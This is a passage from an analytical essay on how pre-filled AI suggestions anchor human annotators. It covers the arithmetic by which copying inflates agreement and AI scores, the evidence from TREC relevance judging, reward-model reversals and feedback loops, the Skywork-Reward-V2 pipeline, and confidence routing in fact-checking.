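ImageNet is a much larger case, although its suggested labels came from search engines and not from a model. It contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers used it for years to measure progress in computer vision. Its creators searched the web for the name of each class, such as "whippet", and showed the results in a grid to crowdworkers, who selected every picture that contained a whippet. The workers did not know what the other classes were and were not asked to choose between a whippet and a similar dog.

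*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) repeated this check for 10,000 of the pictures, but asked annotators about several other plausible labels as well as ImageNet's own. For nearly 40% of the pictures, annotators accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Some pictures contained several objects, but even when annotators saw only one, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for it. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a person who is asked whether a dog is a Scotch terrier can easily say yes when it is another breed.

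Annotators who had to pick one label for the main object from a short list were much less confused. They chose ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the pictures, although it was always among the plausible labels Tsipras and colleagues started from. The search engine had therefore determined many of the labels that later researchers treated as human judgements. The labels Tsipras and colleagues compared were not fully independent, because they used models' predictions to draw up the lists, but their two tasks show how much annotators' answers depend on the question they are asked.

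Preference labelling largely avoids this problem as long as annotators have to choose between the two responses, but not if they only have to say whether they approve of the tool's suggested verdict. When both responses are decent, annotators are likely to answer yes to "Is B a reasonable choice?" and also to the same question about A.

### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Unlike these studies, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates the effect of believing that a suggestion comes from an AI. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to "a colleague" or to an AI grading system. The suggested mark was always wrong. In one version of the exercise, four of the five parts were correct and it deserved 8; in the other, only one part was correct and it deserved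 2. A list beside the exercise stated which parts were right, so the teachers only had to add them up.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the suggested mark of 5 unchanged would be three points out. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers were out by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error when they thought the mark came from a colleague. When the suggested mark was too generous, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

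The AI label thus made teachers more willing to leave a low mark unchanged, but not a high one. This complicates the finding from the New York conversations, where telling annotators that the themes came from an AI made little difference. If the result carries over to preference data, reviewers may leave an unfairly low model score for a response uncorrected more often than an unfairly high one.

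The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues point to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but teachers in both versions rated the human grader as more able than the AI, and they gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences from other teachers were uncertain.

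The AI label also explains only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. Even with a mark from a colleague, teachers on average corrected only about half of a three-point error that they could have found by counting to four. No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so some of the remaining gap may reflect teachers who disagreed that the answer deserved an 8.

### The errors that get through

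The kind of error that survives review matters at least as much as the number of errors. In the emissions experiment, annotators caught 82% of copying slips, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the table but broke a rule about what counts as a valid emissions figure. The experiment used just ten tables, so each percentage depends on very few examples, but the gap is still large. Annotators could find the first two kinds of error by looking at the table, but they had to understand the rules to catch the third.

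Review therefore changes the mix of errors as well as reducing their number. Suppose a model pre-fills 100 wrong labels, of which 50 are visible slips and 50 are conceptual mistakes about a rule. At the rates from the emissions experiment, annotators would catch 41 of the slips and about 15 of the conceptual mistakes. Nearly four in five of the 44 or so remaining errors would be conceptual, so a scan for typing errors would miss most of them.

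The flaws that matter in AI responses are often hard to see. A misquoted figure is easy to find if the source is on the screen, but a legal answer that applies the wrong test, or a proof with an unjustified step, can read smoothly. If a model misses such a flaw and pre-fills the flawed response as the better one, the annotator needs to know the subject to catch the mistake. Goulas and colleagues similarly infer from the teachers they studied that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to notice subtler flaws in AI-generated teaching material. None of these experiments tested this on preference labels, and a well-paid specialist with time to check might do much better than a crowdworker.

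Annotators who lack knowledge can also make the opposite mistake and change a correct suggestion to a wrong one. For one table, from the phone maker BlackBerry, the suggested figure was right, but to see why, an annotator had to know that companies count Scope 2 emissions in two different ways. Only 21% handled it correctly. Because annotators saw only three right suggestions among the seven that counted, this table may account for much of the over-correction in the experiment. The same mistake could occur on the leap-year question. A careful annotator who firmly believes that every fourth year is a leap year would change a correct pre-filled B to A, because B contradicts that belief for 1900.

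## Why agreement and accuracy rise when annotators see the prediction

Labelling projects rarely have an answer key, so managers tend to judge the labels by how often annotators agree with each other, and an AI system by how often it matches the annotators' majority. Pre-filling raises both figures, as it did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. A short calculation shows that both can rise while the labels get worse.

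### Copying as a coin toss

This calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose every item has two possible answers, one of which is right by whatever standard the project has chosen. The AI's pre-filled label is right with probability m, and an annotator working alone is right with probability h. The AI's mistakes and each annotator's own mistakes are independent. For each item, the annotator decides at random whether to copy the pre-filled label, copying it with probability a (the copying rate) and otherwise ignoring it.

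A copied label is right with probability m and any other label with probability h, so

label accuracy = am + (1 − a)h.

An annotator who copies always agrees with the AI. One who doesn't copy agrees with it when both are right or when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to choose. Therefore

agreement with the AI = a + (1 − a)[mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)].

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and annotators are right 75% of the time. If the annotators label blind, a is 0 and their labels are 75% accurate. If they copy the AI half the time, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 72.5%, while agreement with the AI rises from 60% to 80%. If an expert checked 200 labels, the expected number correct would be 145 instead of 150, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

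Pre-filled labels also make annotators agree more with each other. Two blind annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of items. With pre-filled labels, when the AI is right, each annotator is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and two of them agree 78.1% of the time. When the AI is wrong, each is right with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and they agree 53.1% of the time. Since the AI is right on 70% of items, the overall agreement rate is 70.6%.

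Most of that extra agreement is on wrong answers. The share of items that both annotators get right rises only from 56.3% to 57.8%, while the share that both get wrong doubles, from 6.3% to 12.8%. High agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the annotators had no common reason to choose the same answer. A manager who assumed that they had worked independently would infer from 70.6% agreement that each was right about 82% of the time, which is nearly ten points too high.

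### What happens to a majority vote

Projects often collect several labels per item and keep the majority's choice. This works well for blind labels because, with five annotators, the majority is wrong only if at least three make the same mistake. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Pre-filled labels lead the five annotators to make the same mistakes. Of 1,000 items, the AI labels 700 correctly, and the majority gets about 689 of those right. On the other 300, each annotator has a 37.5% chance of being right, so the majority gets about 83 right, for a total of about 772, or 77%. A single label's accuracy falls by 2.5 points, but the vote's accuracy falls by about 13 because shared errors don't cancel out.

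If the manager uses the majority's labels to score the AI, they match its answers on the 689 items that both got right and the 217 that both got wrong, so the AI appears to be 91% accurate. It would have scored 66% against the blind majority's labels, and its true accuracy is 70% in both cases.

Hiring more annotators doesn't fix this. Where the AI is wrong, each annotator is right with probability (1 − a)h. If that is below one half, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the AI's wrong answer. With h at 75%, this happens once the copying rate a passes one third. A very large crowd would then reproduce the AI's labels, which are 70% accurate, and the AI would score 100% against them. The rough estimate of the copying rate for Koo's crowdworkers, who saw false claims about what other people preferred, is 29% to 47%, a range that includes one third.

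### When pre-filling helps

The result depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. The table repeats the calculation for an AI that is right 90% of the time, with the same annotators and copying rate of one half.

| | AI right 70%, blind | AI right 70%, pre-filled | AI right 90%, blind | AI right 90%, pre-filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one label | 75% | 72.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Agreement of one annotator with the AI | 60% | 80% | 70% | 85% |
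| Agreement between two annotators | 62.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy of a five-person majority | 90% | 77% | 90% | 91% |
| AI's measured accuracy against that majority | 66% | 91% | 82% | 96% |

With the better AI, single labels become much more accurate, and the accuracy of majority-vote labels rises slightly, from 89.6% to 91.3%. A project that has an AI this good and wants the most accurate labels should probably pre-fill them with the AI's predictions. The AI's own score is still too high, at 96% instead of 90%.

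The blind majority understates this AI's accuracy by eight points because it is sometimes wrong when the AI is right. That error is larger than the assisted majority's six points, but a blind majority understates every AI's accuracy in the same way as long as the AI's errors are unrelated to the annotators', so a better AI still scores higher. The assisted majority inflates mainly the score of the AI that supplied the labels.

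Pre-filling can also make individual labels more accurate while making the five-person majority vote less accurate. This happens when the AI is more accurate than the annotators, who are right 75% of the time, but is right less than about 88% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the accuracy of a single label rises from 75% to 77.5%, while that of the majority falls from 90% to 84%. A team that checked only individual labels in a pilot would therefore favour pre-filling and make the final dataset less accurate. The case for pre-filling is stronger in projects that collect just one label per item, because they don't use a majority vote.

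Real annotators don't decide at random whether to copy the AI's label, and this affects the results. If they copied half of the right labels but only a fifth of the wrong ones, the majority would be 89% accurate even with the weaker AI, almost as accurate as the blind majority. The AI would still score 78% instead of 70%. Whether annotators can be this selective depends on how easy the errors are to spot. In the emissions experiment, they caught most copying slips but few mistakes about the rules. Blind annotators can also share errors, such as a common misconception about leap years, so 90% is an optimistic estimate of the blind majority's accuracy.

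### Why the labels favour similar systems

Inflated scores would matter less if every system gained equally. To see why they don't, consider any system S and score it against one annotator's label. With probability a the label is the pre-filling AI's answer, and otherwise it is the annotator's own. So

S's score = a × (how often S agrees with the pre-filling AI) + (1 − a) × (how often S agrees with the annotators' own judgement).

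The pre-filled labels always match the predictions of the AI that produced them, so that AI's first term equals a. The term is nearly as large for a system that makes similar mistakes. It is smaller for a system that makes different mistakes, even an equally accurate one, and for a system that avoids the pre-filling AI's mistakes.

A majority vote widens these gaps. In the earlier example, the AI is right 70% of the time and annotators copy half its labels. Measured against the majority label of five such annotators, that AI would score 91%. A second AI that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors would score 61%. A third, also 70% accurate, that gives the first AI's answer on nine items out of ten would score 84%. All three would score 66% against blind labels. A flawless AI would score only 77% against the five-person majority, because it would be marked wrong wherever the majority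 had copied a mistake.

Berzak and colleagues' results for two parsers, Turbo and RBG, fit this pattern. The parsers gave the same full analysis for 87.3% of words. A copying rate of about 39% would account for Turbo's higher score on its own corrected output. At that rate, the formula predicts a score of 84.1 for RBG on the same labels, and RBG scored 84.9. On labels made by correcting RBG's output, the formula predicts 83.9 for Turbo, which scored 84.4.

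### A test in search evaluation

Researchers who build search systems have argued about this problem for years, because they use human labels to decide which system is best. They compare systems mainly at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by NIST, the US standards institute. Teams submit "runs", each containing one system's ranked results for a set of queries. NIST's assessors grade the results' relevance, and a run scores well if it puts relevant passages near the top.

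*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of producing the relevance grades for the 2024 contest, which ranged from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The AI was GPT-4o, used through a tool called UMBRELA.

- **Manual:** assessors graded passages for 27 queries without any AI.
- **Filtered:** UMBRELA discarded passages that it graded 0, and assessors graded the rest for 29 queries without seeing its grades.
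- **Post-edited:** UMBRELA filtered the passages in the same way for 30 queries, but assessors also saw its grades and could change them.
- **Automatic:** UMBRELA's grades stood unchanged for all 301 queries.

Upadhyay and colleagues then ranked the 77 runs by each set of grades and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of run pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of .89 means that about one pair in 18 is in a different order. The table shows how closely the assessors' rankings matched UMBRELA's on the same queries, with each run scored on its first 20 results.

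| How assessors worked | Average match on a single query | Match over all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | .553 | .890 |
| Filtered | .616 | .885 |
| Post-edited | .718 | .867 |

On single queries, the match was much closer when assessors saw the grades, as would be expected if they copied them. The fairest comparison is between the filtered and post-edited rows, because filtering alone removes many chances to disagree. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the three groups contained different queries and assessors chose which queries to judge. No two assessors graded the same query independently, so it is also unknown how closely they would have agreed with each other.

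Over all queries, the rankings were equally close with or without assistance. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic grades can replace manual ones for ranking runs, and that paying people to edit the AI's grades has no obvious benefit.

This is consistent with the calculation, because a ranking of systems can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. UMBRELA graded more generously than the assessors. Among the passages it graded 3 in the manual group, for example, assessors gave 263 the same grade and 384 a 2. Generosity that raises every run's score equally doesn't change their order. Independent mistakes on particular queries also tend to average out. Mistakes distort a ranking when they favour the same systems across many queries.

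The assessors were not always right either. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA marked the passage irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree that it is.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence in favour of the AI's judgments. In the same contest, assessors judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. They agreed with GPT-4o in 56% of cases when working from scratch and 72% when they could see its verdict. If the two sets of topics were equally hard, a copying rate of a little over a third would produce that rise.

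Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. When the original assessor had not seen GPT-4o's verdict, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. When the assessor had seen the verdict, the figures were 52% and 37%. The assessors had sometimes overlooked support that was plainly stated in the middle of a passage. If GPT-4o was more accurate than the assessors, moving towards its verdicts improved their labels. But the sample contained only disagreements, so it excluded any wrong verdicts that the assessors had accepted.

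### Whether the best systems stay on top

A high tau over all 77 runs can hide disagreement about the order of the best ones, because poor systems are easy to tell from good ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the contest in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* and found that tau between the manual and automatic rankings fell to .51 among the top 20 runs. At that value, the rankings disagree on the order of about a quarter of the pairs among the top runs, which is where researchers look for progress.

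Some of that drop would occur with any two sets of labels, since close competitors change places easily. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, labels from some individual human annotators also caused several swaps among the top four systems. But *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) reports that the ten best systems came out in exactly the same order under AI and human labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which used a group of newer AI models, again found good agreement on overall rankings and much weaker agreement on single queries.

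The more serious objection is that automatic grades can favour systems that resemble the judge. Clarke's team entered a run that ordered its results by an LLM's relevance judgements, to see whether this would inflate its automatic grades. It ranked fifth under those grades and 28th under the manual ones.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested the same weakness with an ideal search system, built by sorting results by human labels. Under human labels, it scored .892 on one set of queries, ahead of the best AI-based system at .747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, every AI-based system beat the ideal one, which scored .864 against .947 for the best. The comparison is somewhat biased against Gemini, because a system built from human labels was bound to win under them. It still shows how much a ranking can change when the judge works in a similar way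 to some of the systems being ranked.

Similarity is a matter of degree, as the formula predicts. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight AI models both to order search results and to judge them. Each model tended to favour its own results, then those of other models from the same family. For example, when two versions of RankLLaMA served as judges, the smaller one ranked itself first and the larger second, and the larger one reversed that order.

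This can happen even if developers don't cheat. Clarke and Dietz simulated a contest in which every team used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. The reordering improved the systems as measured by human labels, so honest teams would have good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA's grades were also used to score the systems, tau with the human ranking fell to .63. Among the top five runs it was −.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were reversed. Twelve runs scored above .95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades, but between .68 and .72 on human labels.

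Most of these tests used fully automatic labels, equivalent to a copying rate of 1, so post-edited labels should distort rankings less. But preference labelling can easily create the same overlap. If a developer uses an LLM judge both to improve its chatbot and to pre-fill labels, a comparison with a rival's chatbot on those labels will tend to favour the developer's.

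## What anchored labels do to a reward model and to later rounds of labelling

Copying can also reverse which response a reward model learns to prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators would choose Response B, the short reply about the broken vacuum cleaner, if they labelled blind, but the tool has pre-filled A. If 50 annotators copy the pre-filled label and the other 50 split as they would have blind, 20 for A and 30 for B, the dataset records a 70–30 majority for A.

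In general, if a share q of people would choose A blind and annotators copy at rate a, then

share of labels for A = a + (1 − a)q.

With blind labels, the best-fitting score difference is ln(40/60), or −0.41, which favours B. With the pre-filled labels it is ln(70/30), or +0.85, which favours A.

The pre-filled response wins if its share of the labels is more than one half. The condition a + (1 − a)q > 0.5 rearranges to a(1 − q) > 0.5 − q, and so

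a > (0.5 − q)/(1 − q).

With q at 0.4, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or one in six. The table gives the threshold for other pairs.

| Share who would choose the pre-filled response blind | Copying rate above which it wins anyway |
|---|---|
| 45% | 9% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 0% | 50% |

If pre-filled labels influenced annotators as strongly as the false claims influenced Koo's crowdworkers, annotators would copy them roughly 29% to 47% of the time. A copying rate of 29% would reverse majorities of up to 70% among annotators who hadn't seen the pre-filled label, and a rate of 47% would reverse majorities of up to 94%. A reversal can improve a label, since a good model may pre-fill a correct answer that most people would have missed.

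Many projects collect only a few labels per pair, but a reward model learns from patterns across similar pairs. The share q can therefore also stand for how often people prefer a kind of reply, such as the longer one, across thousands of customer-service questions.

Further training magnifies the error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how a bias in annotators' preferences reaches a chatbot. In the standard theory, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B by exp(β × score difference), where β is the strength of the optimisation. If the chatbot gave each kind of reply half the time before training and β is 5, it would give A 12% of the time after training with the blind labels and 99% of the time with the pre-filled ones.

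Shapira and colleagues studied a bias towards responses that agree with the user, but the formula holds for any bias in the reward model. The effect is small if the chatbot rarely gave one of the two kinds of reply at the start. In their computational experiments, such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tested.

### When the reward model pre-fills the next round

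Suppose the developer now uses the new reward model to pre-fill labels for similar pairs. The model scores A higher, so the tool pre-fills A again. Half of the annotators copy it, and 70% of the new labels favour A. This looks to the developer like new human confirmation of the reward model.

If the first model had pre-filled B, 80% of the labels would have favoured B in that round and every later one. Two developers who hired the same annotators but started from different models could therefore end up with opposite reward models, each apparently confirmed by a large majority of labels.

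The loop can correct itself if copying is rare enough. At a copying rate of 10%, only 46% of the first round's labels favour A, so the new reward model scores B higher and pre-fills it in the next round. B then gets 64% of the labels, which overstates its lead but ranks the responses correctly. At a copying rate of one half, even a unanimous blind preference for B would produce only a tie. At any higher rate, A would win every round, however large the blind majority for B.

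In this calculation, A's share stays at 70% from round to round because the annotators' own tastes don't change, but an experiment suggests that they might. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

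New participants then judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could revise their own. Before working with the classifier, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. While working with it, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their first answers, before seeing the classifier's, and 61.4% in the last block. These first answers were technically blind labels, but earlier exposure to the classifier had already influenced them. If annotators' tastes shifted by a similar amount, from 40% to about 46% in favour of A, the copying rate needed to reverse the overall preference would fall from 17% to 7%.

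The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its own bias was also 3 points, but when they used random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. A reward model that pre-fills whichever response it scores higher can likewise turn a slight preference in the labels into the same suggestion on every similar pair.

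Judging faces after half a second is very different from comparing two chatbot replies, and the researchers did not complete the loop by retraining the classifier on the later answers. In another of their tasks, working with an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate, so a loop can also spread good judgement.

### Random mistakes and mistakes in one direction

Large datasets can average out random mistakes, but copying pushes labels in one direction. In the vacuum cleaner case, copying changed 30 of the 100 labels, all from B to A. If 30% of the labels had instead flipped at random, 18 would have changed from B to A and 12 from A to B. B would still have won, by 54 to 46.

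Random flips shrink the score difference from −0.41 to −0.16, but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels. With these flips, the developer would need about six times as many labels to be equally sure that B was ahead. Collecting more pre-filled labels would instead make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) draw the same distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a theoretical paper about stressed annotators. Independent errors that centre on the true preference average out, but persistent shifts in one direction do not. A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with the point about independent errors. Random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, but the predicted scaling trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that more comparisons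 would help the noise average out.

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment, also tested how flipped labels affect reward models. He trained two small ones, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels. He measured their accuracy (the share of unaltered test pairs on which they scored the chosen response higher) and their margin (the average difference between the two scores).

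The margin between scores fell much faster than accuracy. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flipped labels and by 4.5 at 30%. This is expected with random flips, because accuracy depends on which score is higher, not on how far apart the scores are. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the drop in margin.

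The effect also depended on which pairs were flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. If this holds generally, wrong pre-filled labels would do the most damage on close pairs, where annotators have the least reason to overrule a suggestion. But the result is surprising, because the clearest pairs should carry the most information.

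Another experiment on the same dataset suggests the opposite. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the data and flipped the 25% of labels that conflicted with its predictions. A chatbot trained on the flipped labels then won 55.7% of comparisons with a baseline, while one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. An LLM judged the comparisons, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed an improvement. Still, the two results suggest that the effect of flipping uncertain pairs depends heavily on how researchers select them.

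Finally, Wu used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted reward model. The model trained on 50% flipped labels did no better than a random pick, as expected, since labels flipped half the time are random. But the score it gave its own pick kept rising as the number of responses increased. The highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of four even if the scores are unrelated to quality, so a rising score is not evidence that the responses are improving.

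All of these flips were simulated, so no annotator saw a pre-filled label, and the test labels were unchanged. In a project with pre-filled labels, the test set would probably be labelled the same way as the training set, and accuracy might not fall at all. On pairs like the vacuum cleaner one, a reward model trained and tested on blind labels would choose B and match 60% of the test labels, while one trained and tested on the pre-filled labels would choose A and match 70%. The second model would score ten percentage points higher despite having learned the opposite preference.

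### Eight rounds of Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a real pipeline of this kind in unusual detail. Its team gathered 40 million already labelled preference pairs from public datasets and ran eight rounds of checking and retraining on up to a million of them. The team then filtered the rest automatically and trained its main reward models on the 26 million pairs that remained.

Annotators saw the conversation, both responses and notes written by LLMs. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Annotators based their decisions on these notes, which they could correct. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have an LLM run any code. They could also consult LLMs on other points, but were not allowed to leave the whole decision to one.

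LLMs also marked individual responses as correct or incorrect in advance to save time on objective questions. If they marked one response correct and the other incorrect, an annotator who saw the marks effectively had a pre-filled label, even if the answer field was empty. Annotators still read the responses but spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair, far less than the 12-minute average for *PRIMEAPE*.

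The team called human labels "gold" and LLM labels "silver". In each round, the team trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. The software fetched up to eight similar new pairs for every gold pair the model got wrong. It fetched fewer for pairs the model got right, such as four if the model gave the right answer a probability of 60% and one if it gave 90%. LLMs then labelled the new pairs, using instructions that included similar human-labelled examples.

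This directs effort to the reward model's weaknesses, but only those the gold labels reveal. If an annotator and the reward model had both picked up the same mistake from an LLM, the test would count the model's answer as correct and fetch few similar pairs. The automatic stage could miss shared mistakes in the same way. One of its filters kept a label without further checks if the reward model gave it a probability above 50%, and sent only the disagreements to LLMs. Another filter added a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels.

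The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. Some benchmarks rely partly on LLM judgements, which could favour a model trained on LLM-influenced labels. But the new model also did much better on a benchmark with checkable answers, scoring 83.4 against 64.4. On votes by Chatbot Arena users, who see no model's verdict before voting, it scored 77.3 against 64.2. A reward model that the team trained only on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4 on the same test. These results are good evidence that the pipeline did more than reproduce the judgements it started from.

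It is harder to tell how the assistance affected the annotators. The team tested three versions of the labelling task by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. The reward model's average benchmark score was initially 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points with labels made from the conversation and responses alone, by 1.1 points when annotators also had the LLM-written notes, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol with search and LLM tools. On this measure, assisted labels were more useful than unassisted ones.

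However, the comparison cannot show how much annotators copied the LLM opinions. The full protocol combined those opinions with search results and code execution, and no group had the evidence without the opinions. Annotators also labelled each set of pairs in only one way, so the results don't show which labels changed. The published scores are averages across benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the extra help improved agreement with the Arena votes or mainly with checkable answers.

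The team's agreement figures have a different weakness, because annotators had LLM tools available when they produced the gold labels. People working without LLM tools matched those labels less often than LLMs combined with human curation did. The unassisted people may have been less accurate, or they may have scored lower because LLMs had influenced the gold labels. A third set of labels, made by experts without LLMs, could have distinguished between these explanations.

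### Loops without new human judgement

The Skywork team also ran the eight rounds with LLMs and reward models but no human guidance. The reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance. This gap is indirect evidence that the annotators did more than copy the LLMs, since copied labels should have added little. Some of the gap may still have come from the search engine or stronger LLMs that the annotators consulted.

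Xu and colleagues found a larger gap. Their method starts with labels from an LLM, trains a reward model on them and sends people the pairs whose labels conflict most with the reward model's scores. After people check a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, it keeps many of the labels that the scores strongly support. Five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while adding human labels for 4% of the working set in each round raised it to 87.7%.

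No annotators took part in this experiment, however. The "human" answers came from the existing dataset, whose annotators had never seen the LLM's labels. A live project would have to deliberately hide those labels from its annotators. The answers were also not purely human, because a reward model had flipped 25% of them, and the researchers used the altered labels as ground truth throughout. Flipping the labels that a reward model disagrees with makes the data easier for another reward model to predict, so 87.7% probably overstates the agreement with the original annotators.

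Methods that correct a model with a small human-labelled sample also need those human labels to be independent. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains on many machine labels and uses a few human ones to estimate how much the machine labels bias the training. More machine labels reduce random error but not bias, so the correction has to come from the human sample. In the vacuum cleaner case, a model that always chooses A differs from blind annotators on 60% of labels. If half of the annotators copy the model's answer, the difference shrinks to 30%, and the correction would detect only half of the model's error.

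## What to show annotators, and when

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the effect of search results from that of LLM opinions, which the Skywork team's comparison could not do. They gave annotators nine kinds of AI help with the same task, and also tested whether people need to label every item or only those on which the AI is unsure.

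The task was fact-checking, so every label was either right or wrong. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the annotator judges a sentence about nutrients fertilising algae. Three specially trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The annotators in the experiments came from the recruitment site Prolific and had no special training in fact-checking.

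The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict, so 30 out of 40 would mean a confidence of 75%.

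### Sending people the doubtful items

Individual annotators without help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several annotators was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so a project that had to choose between them would choose the AI. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Confidence routing takes advantage of this:

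1. The AI labels all 1,918 sentences and reports its confidence in each label.
2. The project keeps the AI's label on the 1,638 sentences where confidence is above 62%. About 1,513 of these labels are right.
3. Several people label each of the other 280 sentences without seeing the AI's answer, and the project keeps the majority's choice. About 200 of these labels are right, compared with about 169 if the AI had labelled them.

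The combined labels are 89.3% accurate, better than either the AI or people alone, and people have to label only 15% of the sentences. For this to work, the AI has to be more accurate when it is more confident, and people must not struggle with the same sentences as the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same data they tested it on, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

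About 125 of the 205 or so remaining errors are on sentences that nobody checks. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a way to score the risk of an LLM judge's individual decisions. It warns that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct decision, especially if several judges share the same systematic errors, and recommends using such scores to decide what people should review first, not to automate high-stakes decisions. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an LLM rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the types of item where the LLM's ratings are a poor guide. A project that uses routing could similarly send people a random share of the items the model is confident about, too.

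Routing is harder to justify for preferences. An LLM judge that chooses Response B in 95% of its runs on the vacuum cleaner question is consistent, but the share of customers who prefer B may not be 95%. Even if the judge's confidence matched the split among people, routing would hide that split. If 90% of people preferred B, the project would keep only the judge's "B" and lose the preference of the 10% who prefer A. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as an area where people are more accurate than AI by definition. On that view, routing can make preference labels cheaper but not more accurate.

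Annotators may also label differently if they know they were given an item because the AI was unsure. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used conservation data, found that people became significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had passed a case to them but were not shown its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions from clinicians partly prevented the harm done by wrong ones, but that clinicians who knew the AI was abstaining missed significantly more real problems. Annotators who compare responses might similarly take the AI's uncertainty as a hint that the two are equally good, and choose "Tie" too often. Mixing doubtful items with randomly chosen ones, all unmarked, would avoid giving this hint.

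### Nine kinds of help

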